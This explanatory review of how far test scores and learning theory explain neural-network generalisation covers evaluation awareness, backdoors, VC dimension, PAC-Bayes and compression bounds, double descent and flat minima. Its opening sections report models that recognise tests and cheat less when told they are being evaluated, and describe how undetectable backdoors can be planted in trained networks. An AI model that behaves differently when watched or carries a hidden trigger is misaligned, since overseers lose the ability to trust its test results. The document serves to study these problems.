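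Donnelly and colleagues tried to get firmer evidence by training a model to add the sign § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. In one set-up, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but to only 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations using three families of methods, none of which worked reliably.

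### Whether recognition changes the result

Recognising a test doesn't distort a model's score unless the model also changes its behaviour. Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

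*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for significantly raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated aim was correct.

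The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added revealed both that there was a test and that it was about behaviour. If the aim a model infers matters most, testers can't correct their scores with a standard deduction for awareness, because they don't know what aim each model infers for a given test.

Developers have not adequately measured how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In June, Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models had, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For the later Mythos 5.2, it used a judge model and readings of the activations to estimate that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company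 says very little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

### Tests made from real use

One way to keep a model from recognising a test is to make the test closely resemble ordinary use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of such conversations as tests, about the same share as for real traffic.

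This comes much closer to meeting Hoeffding's condition about the source, and the forecasts were useful. They generally fell within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model did about as well as the simulation. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, which are the cases in which a developer most needs a forecast.

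Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't have the conversations. Forecasts based on a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That is better than one might expect from data that old.

Old conversations are less useful when a new model can do things that its predecessors could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company first gave to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from these incidents and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use.

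### Faults that no feasible test can find

The faults described so far have been accidental, and a lucky or well-informed tester might find them. Someone who trains a network for others can also plant a fault on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. The bank tests the network on new applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it.

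They proved that the bank may have no practical way of discovering this by testing. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning ones that nobody can forge in a feasible amount of computing time. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can turn any classifier into one with such a backdoor. A tester who can query both the original and the altered version on any inputs they choose still has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two differ. The altered network is practically as accurate as the original, so a good test score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

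A second theorem shows that testers who have the weights and the training data also have no feasible way to detect the backdoor. The theorem relies on different assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for particular training methods, including one for a simple kind of network with a single hidden layer. It does not establish that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model. Neither theorem implies that ordinary training produces undetectable faults by accident.

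*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also shows a limit on attackers who only add mislabelled examples to the training data and never change the weights directly, as many do. If a hidden rule enters the network only through those labels, a defender with the weights can reconstruct it from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. This is because the defender can run the same training that taught the network the rule. But the defender must already have inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding them is often the main difficulty.

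In practice, defenders struggle to detect even backdoors that nobody has proved undetectable. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme on the problem for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), presents useful detection methods for smaller networks but describes the problem as unsolved for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea. The programme also found that networks develop similar weaknesses without any attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass.

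### The question that a score answers

A score from a properly run test shows how often, on average, a particular network fails on cases from the source that supplied the test. For many purposes, that is enough. A post office that uses a network to sort letters, for example, can test it every week on a random sample of the previous week's letters and doesn't need to know how the network recognises digits.

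A test score does not show how a network will handle kinds of input missing from the test, whether it has failures too rare to have appeared, or whether it gave right answers for reasons that will hold elsewhere. More tests can help with each of these if someone knows what to vary. People need to know something about how the network produces its answers to choose the right variation without luck, or to rule out a failure across all inputs.

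The counting network shows how useful that knowledge can be. Its formula shows that for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output equals the sum of the inputs when that sum is at most 1, and 2 minus the sum when it is greater. This describes the network's output for infinitely many inputs, rather than only the four in the table of correct answers.

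## Why counting parameters fails to explain generalisation

Test scores show that networks generalise, but not why. Learning theorists have looked for an explanation that would also provide a guaranteed limit on the expected error, calculated from the training examples without a separate test. The oldest approach counts the functions that a learning method could have returned. For a neural network, that count depends on the number of parameters, and the resulting guarantees are worthless for deep networks.

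### One guarantee for every function

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the training error, because training chooses the network to fit the examples. As with the team that announced the best of 1,000 tested networks, the solution is to widen the margin until it holds for every candidate at once.

Call the set of all functions that the method could return the model class, H, and suppose that it has a finite number of members, |H|. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given member is off by t or more on n random examples is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to at least one member is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound:

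P(some member of H is off by t or more) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nt²)

Now set the right-hand side to δ, the risk of failure that one will accept, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

Theorists call this uniform convergence, because the training error comes close to the expected error for every function in the class at once. The guarantee therefore holds however training picks its function. The margin depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so the guarantee can be useful for quite large classes. With a billion functions, 50,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the margin is 1.6 percentage points.

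A network with a million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, can represent up to 2^32,000,000 functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million, so with 50,000 examples the margin is 14.9, or 1,490 percentage points. The resulting bound is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to ten percentage points would take 1.1 billion examples.

Suppose instead that the network, even with a million parameters, could be described in 10,000 bits, using a format fixed before anyone saw the data. There are only 2^10,000 such descriptions, so the margin is 0.26. If the network made no mistakes in training, it would get at most 26% of new cases wrong, which is a weak but meaningful guarantee.

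### Capacity

If parameters are continuous, H is infinite and the formula is useless. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem in 1971 by counting the ways a class can label a set of inputs. If each label is yes or no, k inputs have 2^k possible labellings. The VC dimension of a class is the largest k for which the class can produce all 2^k labellings of some set of k inputs.

For example, a single unit with two inputs can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but it cannot produce all 16 labellings of any four points, so its VC dimension is three. One labelling it cannot produce is the task from the first section, where the answer is yes if exactly one input is on. The VC dimension measures a class's capacity, or how flexibly it can fit different data. If a class could have fitted almost any data, its fit to the training data is poor evidence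 that it will do well on new data.

According to *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), the central theorem of the classical theory is that a class has uniform convergence, whatever the source of the data, if and only if its capacity is finite. A lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee.

The capacity of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for large networks these bounds are vacuous too. But the number of parameters does not by itself determine capacity. The family of classifiers that answer yes wherever sin(αx) is above zero has a single parameter, α, yet its VC dimension is infinite. For any number of well-chosen points, every possible labelling can be produced by some α that makes the curve oscillate fast enough.

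### Networks that learn random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found that the networks people train in practice have the large capacity their size suggests. They took CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced the labels of its 50,000 training pictures with random ones. They then trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, even though no pattern linked the pictures to their labels, and training took only slightly longer than usual.

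The researchers also trained the networks on the true labels, with and without regularisers, which are techniques to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. For example, weight decay penalises large weights, and data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each picture, such as random crops.

| Network | Parameters | True labels, regularisers on: test accuracy | True labels, regularisers off: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
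|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.1% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

After training on true labels, a small Inception network classifies 86% of new pictures correctly. After training on random labels, the same network does no better on new pictures than guessing, which would score 10%. Its training accuracy is 100% in both cases, so neither the number of parameters nor the training error can explain the difference.

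Zhang and colleagues also replaced the pictures with random noise. The networks still fitted the data, and they began to converge sooner than with real pictures and random labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. With the true labels, turning off every regulariser lowered its test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, which is still about 600 times better than guessing. With two regularisers turned on, the network still fitted 91.2% of random labels. The regularisers therefore helped, but they did not determine whether the network learned or memorised. AlexNet was an exception, because it could not fit random labels on CIFAR10 with weight decay turned on.

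Even a relatively small network can memorise its training data. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d numbers each. The construction combines the numbers in each example into one, so that the examples lie at different points on a line. It puts the bend of one ReLU unit just before each example, then sets the output weights from left to right. Each unit outputs zero for the earlier examples, so its weight can be set to correct the output for its own example without changing theirs. For CIFAR10, with colour images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many.

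### Whether training reaches only a few functions

A defender of the classical theory can reply that a network's nominal capacity is irrelevant. Gradient descent might reach only a small fraction of the functions the architecture can represent, and in that case the hypothesis class H should contain only the functions it can reach.

The random labels also undermine this reply, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. If the reachable class were small, uniform convergence would hold for it whatever the labels. Training error on random labels would then be close to the expected error of 90%, but it was zero. Since ordinary training can reach functions whose training and expected errors differ by 90 percentage points, a guarantee that covers everything it can reach must allow for a gap that large, even when the labels are true.

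Other classical measures have the same problem. Rademacher complexity is essentially a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels on average, so a network that can fit any random labels gets close to the worst possible value. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example could change the trained network. It depends on the training algorithm and not on how the labels relate to the pictures, so it cannot distinguish the network that generalises from the one that does not.

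Noisy data pose a further problem. Suppose 10% of the labels from some source are wrong at random, so even the best possible classifier has an expected error of 10%. A network that interpolates fits the training data perfectly, including the noise, so its training error is zero and its expected error is at least ten percentage points higher. More data cannot bring this gap below ten points, whereas the margin in a classical bound shrinks towards zero as data are added.

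Training on real pictures may never return the functions that it reaches on random labels. A theorist could therefore still use uniform convergence by applying it only to the functions that training returns for the data source in question.

### A case in which uniform convergence must fail

Many researchers replaced the parameter count in generalisation bounds with norms, which measure the size of the weights or how far training has moved them. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained a five-layer network on different numbers of examples, n, from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weights moved further when there were more examples to fit. At those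 rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 3.3 and make the bound 6.6 times larger. These results came from updating the weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

The two then proved that in some cases no refinement can help. Their simplest example is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A few inputs carry the signal, and the rest, which far outnumber the training examples, are random noise. After one pass of gradient descent, the signal adds 4 to the score of the correct class. On a training example the noise adds about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example the noise doesn't match anything in the weights and adds almost nothing, so the classifier gets nearly every new example right.

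If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set but keep the signal and the labels the same, the noise contributes −32, the total score is about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the reversed training set was exactly as probable as the original.

Under uniform convergence, a theorist can ignore a small share of possible datasets, say 5%. On each of the rest, the error of every function that training might return must be within some margin of its expected error. But each function has its own reversed dataset, on which it gets almost every example wrong, and that dataset is ordinary for the other functions. Leaving out 5% of datasets can't remove all of these, so the margin has to be almost 100 points, although the true gap between training error and expected error is almost zero. This holds even if the class contains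 only functions that training really returns and that have tiny expected errors.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point was on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1. The network did well on new points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong. Its boundary between the spheres was in roughly the right place but had a small kink around every training point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn functions that are simple overall but complicated in tiny regions where new examples almost never fall.

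The proof covers particular set-ups and leaves open whether uniform convergence could explain generalisation in networks trained with explicit regularisers. It also does not contradict the classical theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain how well one algorithm performs on one source of data.

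### Giving some functions a narrower margin

The union bound divides the risk of failure equally, so that each function gets a share of δ/|H|. Nothing in the mathematics requires equal shares. Before seeing the data, someone can give each function h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and a share of δP(h). The same calculation then gives

expected error of h ≤ training error of h + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

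With equal weights, this is the classical formula again, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) observes. (The 2 inside the logarithm disappears because this version only limits how far the expected error can lie above the training error.) With unequal weights, the formula depends on the weight of the function that training returned rather than on the size of the class.

The weights can come from file sizes. In a chosen file format, a function whose file is L bits long gets the weight 2^−L, so ln(1/P(h)) is L ln 2. (The weights add up to at most 1 if no valid file is the beginning of another.) A network that compresses to 10,000 bits then has a margin of about 0.26, even if the format can also describe every other network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress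 it, and put the file size into the formula.

The set of weights P is called the prior. It need not be anyone's real opinion, and training need not make any use of it. A poor choice makes the guarantee loose but not false, provided that the choice came before the data. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, add a posterior, Q. This is a spread of networks chosen after seeing the data, for example the trained weights plus some random noise. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The guarantee then applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q. One common form is

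average expected error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q. It measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If Q contains a single network h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), as before. If many nearby weight settings work equally well, Q can spread over them, and the divergence is smaller because Q doesn't have to specify the exact weights.

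If only the first four bits of each parameter matter in the million-parameter network, and the other 28 can be random, then specifying the network takes 4 million bits instead of 32 million. The margin falls from 14.9 to 5.3, which is still vacuous. With 50,000 examples, the margin is below 1 only if specifying the network takes fewer than about 144,000 bits, or about a seventh of a bit per parameter.

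In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy were the first to get a non-vacuous generalisation bound for a deep network with many more parameters than training examples. It applied to a network with randomly drawn weights, trained on MNIST. According to Wilson, their bounds were non-vacuous for real digits and vacuous for noisy ones, as the random-label experiment suggests they should be. By 2022, a team led by Sanae Lotfi could certify with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10. To get bounds this good, researchers had to change considerably how they trained their networks.

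### Bounds for language models

Language models have far more parameters, but they also have far more data. The first bounds for them treated each training document as one example, and modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A bound on a language model's loss is vacuous if it is no better than the loss of guessing every token at random. To get a bound below that level, researchers had to compress GPT-2 models so severely that the models produced ungrammatical text.

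In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated tokens, rather than documents, as the data points. Tokens in a text are not independent, so they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a related one that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models in practical use with up to 70 billion parameters, with no compression beyond rounding each parameter to between two and four bits. At two bits per parameter, the largest model takes up 140 billion bits and has 1.2 trillion tokens of data, or about 0.12 bits per token. The million-parameter network had 640 bits per picture. The much larger network is therefore in the better position, which a parameter count alone does not show.

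The guarantee covers only contexts that occurred in the training text, with the next token drawn afresh. If "So long and thanks for" was in the data, the bound covers the model's performance on other continuations of those words, but not on sentences that begin differently.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened this kind of bound and tested it on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed amount of computing power. The formula is

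gap ≤ C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + loss from rounding

where C is roughly ln 2 times the number of bits per training token, V is the number of possible tokens and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. With three bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, the gap comes to at most about 1.8, on top of a training loss of about 2. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.5%. The guarantee lowers this to about 2.2%, and random guessing would give 0.002%. So the bound is far from vacuous and also far from the truth, since the measured gap is tiny when a model sees its data only once.

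The newest bounds, in *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), come from a better compression method that doesn't store any weights. A student model generates candidate pieces of text, a teacher model trained on real data selects one, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the file only has to record the teacher's selections. Where the two models' predictions agree, recording a selection takes almost no space. The compressed files average about one bit per parameter. By Finzi's formula, going from four bits per parameter to one reduces the sum of the two largest terms from about 2.0 to about 0.6.

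These bounds get tighter as models grow. When Qiu and colleagues compared models with the same loss, the larger ones compressed to smaller files. For a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the guarantee was best after about one pass and then got worse, which is a sensible warning about repetition. However, the guarantee covers only the student, and nobody has a matching one for the teacher. Nagarajan and Kolter had raised this difficulty in their linear example, where deleting the noise weights gives a classifier with an excellent bound, but that bound cannot be extended to the original classifier.

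Some researchers avoid the problem of size by deriving bounds that depend on only part of the system. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts only the change that later training makes to an existing model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) leaves out the weights and considers only the choice of prompt. Even then, there are enough possible prompts to make a bound vacuous when there are few examples, unless the prior favours plausible prompts.

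### Measures that should track the gap

A loose bound could still help to explain generalisation if it rose and fell with the true gap. The norms do not track the gap reliably, even in simple models. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with a method that picks the smallest-norm solution among those with zero training error. The norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved.

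In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues ran a much larger test. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and compared over 40 measures with the observed generalisation gaps. Several norm-based measures tended to fall as the gap grew, when they should have risen. Measures of how much disturbance the weights can tolerate, which are closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds, did better. But these results were averages over many comparisons, and when Dziugaite and colleagues looked at the worst cases the following year, they found no measure that worked under all the conditions they tried.

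Michael Gastpar and colleagues later proved that, for networks with enough capacity to fit any training data, no error bound calculated only from the training data and the trained network can be close to the true error for every learning method and every source of data.

In a simplified version of the argument, someone draws a secret rule at random from all possible yes-or-no labellings of an enormous set of inputs and uses it to label a small training set. One learner, by luck or inside knowledge, returns the secret rule. Another returns a random labelling that agrees with the training set. The first is always right, while the second is wrong on about half of all new inputs. In both cases an observer sees a training set and a random-looking function that fits it, so no number calculated from those two things can be close to the true error rate in both cases.

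Real data is very different from randomly labelled data, so the theorem does not rule out a tight bound for photographs or English text. But such a bound must rely on an assumption about the data or on knowledge of how the training method behaves.

### Whether the old theory was enough

Wilson thinks the mystery has been exaggerated. He accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail to explain generalisation, because both depend on the range of patterns a class of functions can fit. Bounds that weight functions by a prior do not have this fault, and they have existed for decades. He thinks these bounds already account for the success of networks with more parameters than examples, their harmless fitting of noise, and double descent, a pattern in test error that the next section explains.

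Wilson's favourite example is a polynomial rather than a neural network. It has powers of x up to 150 and is fitted with a penalty that increases for higher powers. When the data lie near a simple curve, the fit uses mostly low powers and predicts well. When the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers to fit the noise. Like the networks that learned random labels, the polynomial can memorise data but doesn't when there is a simple pattern to find. Wilson also reproduces the results for partly random CIFAR10 labels with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method.

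Compression bounds do separate true labels from random ones. Describing 50,000 random labels with ten options each takes about 166,000 bits in any format, so for nearly all such labellings, the file for a network that has memorised them can't be much shorter. For such a network, the formula gives a margin of at least 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on true labels can have a much shorter file. Zhang and colleagues had written that no one had found a precise formal sense in which these enormous networks are simple, and Wilson answers that compressed size is such a sense.

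Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers, reply that this kind of bound does not fully explain generalisation. It is tight only if the networks that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior. The classical theory did not need this condition, because a small hypothesis class guarantees a small generalisation gap for any source of data. Lotfi's team justified their prior by pointing to the structure in real datasets, which is a reasonable assumption about the world but does not follow from the theorem. Compressed size also depends on the format, and a different format can make a short file long.

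The objection about formats is the weaker of the two, because anyone who fixes a format in advance and then finds a short file has a valid guarantee, however arbitrary the format. Researchers who work on these bounds largely concede the other objection. Finzi and colleagues say that their argument gives evidence that a model's complexity is low but "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to tend more strongly towards compressible solutions.

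Testing a fixed network on 10,000 fresh cases estimates its expected error to within 1.4 percentage points, and no compression bound for a large network comes close to that precision. The bounds are therefore mainly useful as explanations. They show that a network with far more parameters than examples can generalise without breaking any law of statistics, and that a short description is enough to ensure it. But a network's compressed size can be measured only after training, so the bounds don't explain what most needs explaining, which is why gradient descent on real data found a compressible network when the same architecture could have memorised every example.

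## Why training finds solutions that generalise

One could train the small Inception network on CIFAR10's 50,000 training pictures with their true labels, plus the 10,000 test pictures with wrong labels. Because the network can memorise random labels, it could presumably fit all of these, giving it zero error on the training pictures and 100% error on the test pictures. Ordinary training uses only the 50,000 training pictures, which those same weights would fit perfectly, yet in practice it produces a network that classifies 86% of new pictures correctly.

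Something must make training favour one perfect fit to the data over another. Learning theorists call this preference the method's inductive bias, or its implicit bias if nobody designed it. It could come from gradient descent or from the architecture. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an introduction to a neighbouring field of mathematics, still reports only partial results on implicit bias, all for simplified models. The best understood of these models is linear regression, where theorists can work out exactly which fit training produces.

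### The fit that gradient descent chooses

Suppose a model computes w1x1 + w2x2, and its only training example has the inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5. Any weights with w1 + 2w2 = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−5, 5). The gradient of the squared loss is 2 × (output − 5) × (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). If training starts from (0, 0), the only perfect fit it can reach is (1, 2). The squares of these weights add up to 5, the smallest sum of any perfect fit.

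The same holds with more examples and more weights. Each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. Any other perfect fit differs from the final weights by a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, and by Pythagoras' theorem adding such a vector increases their norm. So gradient descent from zero, with a small enough learning rate, converges to the perfect fit with the smallest norm, a known result that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) build on in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. This happens even though the loss has no term for the size of the weights. The result also depends on the starting point. In the two-weight example, training from (2, −1) would end at (3, 1), which fits just as well but has a larger norm.

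### Double descent

Whether small weights generalise well depends on the data. Suppose there are 100 training examples with p inputs each. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The answer is a weighted sum of all p inputs plus noise of variance 1, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free answer, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

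This error has two parts. The variance comes from fitting the noise in the training answers, and the bias is what the method would miss even without noise. With n examples, their average values are

variance = p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1
bias = 0 for p ≤ n, and 1 − n/p for p > n

| Inputs | Variance | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
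| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Hastie and colleagues proved simpler versions of these formulas for very large n and p, without assuming a normal distribution. These give a variance of 9 at 90 inputs and 10 at 110, and nearly the same figures as the original formulas elsewhere.

The error peaks where the model has just enough weights to fit every example. At that point only one perfect fit exists, and it may need very large weights to reproduce the noise. With more inputs, the model can fit the examples using more but smaller weights, so the variance falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this second fall "double descent" and reported it for neural networks and several other methods. Alicia Curth and colleagues have since argued that for some of the other methods the second descent disappears if one measures capacity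 properly, but they did not address deep learning.

In this example, the model does worse than predicting zero throughout the second descent. Past the peak, its error is 1 − n/p + n/(p − n − 1), which is always above 1, the error from predicting zero, because the last term is larger than n/p. A hundred examples cover only 100 of the p directions in which the inputs can vary, and the smallest-norm fit captures none of the signal in the others. With a stronger signal, where the squares of the true weights add up to 5, the fit beats predicting zero once there are more than about 125 inputs, but it still does worse than a model fitted to a problem with 10 inputs.

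With the same training method, the result changes if the inputs are noisy readings of a few hidden quantities that determine the answer. Each new input then adds information about those quantities. For natural choices of the settings, Hastie and colleagues found that the error keeps falling as inputs are added past the threshold and is lowest when there are far more inputs than examples.

### Where the noise can hide

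*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which the smallest-norm fit can reproduce all the noise in its training data and still predict almost as well as possible. The data must vary strongly in far fewer directions than there are examples, and weakly, by roughly similar amounts, in far more directions than there are examples. The total weak variation must also be small enough not to obscure the signal.

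Take 1,000 examples whose inputs have variance 1 in ten directions and variance 0.0001 in 100,000 others. Up to a constant factor, the noise adds this much to the error:

noise variance × (10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.02 × noise variance

The first fraction is the usual error from estimating ten weights from 1,000 examples. The second is the error added by interpolation, and it is small because every example has its own pattern in the weak directions. Tiny weights spread across those directions can reproduce the noise on each training example, but they barely change the prediction for a new example, which has a different pattern. The fit keeps about 99% of the weight on the ten strong directions.

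If the true answer depended on the weak directions instead, the same procedure would recover only about 1% of the signal, because 1,000 examples cover 1,000 of the 100,000 directions. Interpolation is therefore harmless here only if the signal lies in the strong directions.

The conditions under which interpolation is harmless can be narrow. With infinitely many directions and a fixed source of data, if the variance in the k-th direction falls as 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), interpolation is harmless only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. A much wider range of variance patterns makes interpolation harmless when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when the size of the weights is measured by other norms, such as the sum of their absolute values, whether interpolation is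 harmless can depend greatly on whether the data are normally distributed.

### Treating a wide network as a linear model

The neural tangent kernel carries these results over to some neural networks. If training changes each weight only slightly, the output for an input x is approximately

output at the start + Σ (slope of the output in weight i) × (change in weight i)

This is linear regression with one input per weight, where each input is the slope of the network's output with respect to that weight. Gradient descent therefore finds the smallest change in the weights that fits the data. The kernel is a number for each pair of examples, calculated by multiplying their slopes for each weight and adding up the products. It measures how far a training step on one example moves the output for the other. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that this description becomes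 exact for suitably initialised networks as the width of their layers approaches infinity.

The kernel also determines what the network learns first. With a squared loss, the error in each of the kernel's main directions shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the kernel's strength in that direction and t is the training time. At t = 5, less than 1% of the initial error remains where λ is 1, but 95% remains where λ is 0.01. If the true pattern lies in the strong directions and the noise mostly in the weak ones, the network learns the pattern well before it memorises the noise.

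The main objection is that a network in this regime hardly learns any features. Its slopes stay as the random starting weights made them, whereas practical networks greatly change their internal representation of the data. Hastie and colleagues accept that their results apply to networks only in this "lazy" regime. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the kernel's change during training reached 4.8 times its original size. Fixed-kernel theory proves that enormous networks can generalise for reasons theorists understand, but it does not cover most of the networks people use.

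### Flat minima and noisy training

An older proposal is that generalisation depends on the shape of the loss around the final weights. A minimum is flat if the weights can move some distance before the loss rises much, and sharp if they cannot. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better. Each weight at a flat minimum can be specified with fewer digits, which also makes a PAC-Bayes bound tighter. On this view, stochastic gradient descent finds flat minima because its randomly chosen batches keep moving the weights out of sharp ones.

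A fair amount of evidence links wide minima to better generalisation. Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that training with large batches, which is less noisy, led to sharper minima and worse results on new data. In *Entropy-SGD* (2016), Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues introduced an algorithm designed to find wide minima, and it compared well with ordinary training. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) found that a measure of how many good settings surround the final weights predicted generalisation well in both shallow and deep networks.

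But sharpness depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights a network uses. Suppose a network computes a × ReLU(b × x) and has one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1. The weights a = 1, b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function. Raising b by 0.1 increases the squared loss from 0 to 0.01 in the first case and from 0 to 1 in the second. Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that this kind of rescaling makes flatness hard to measure. Rescaling changes the sharpness without changing any prediction, so raw sharpness cannot be what makes a network generalise.

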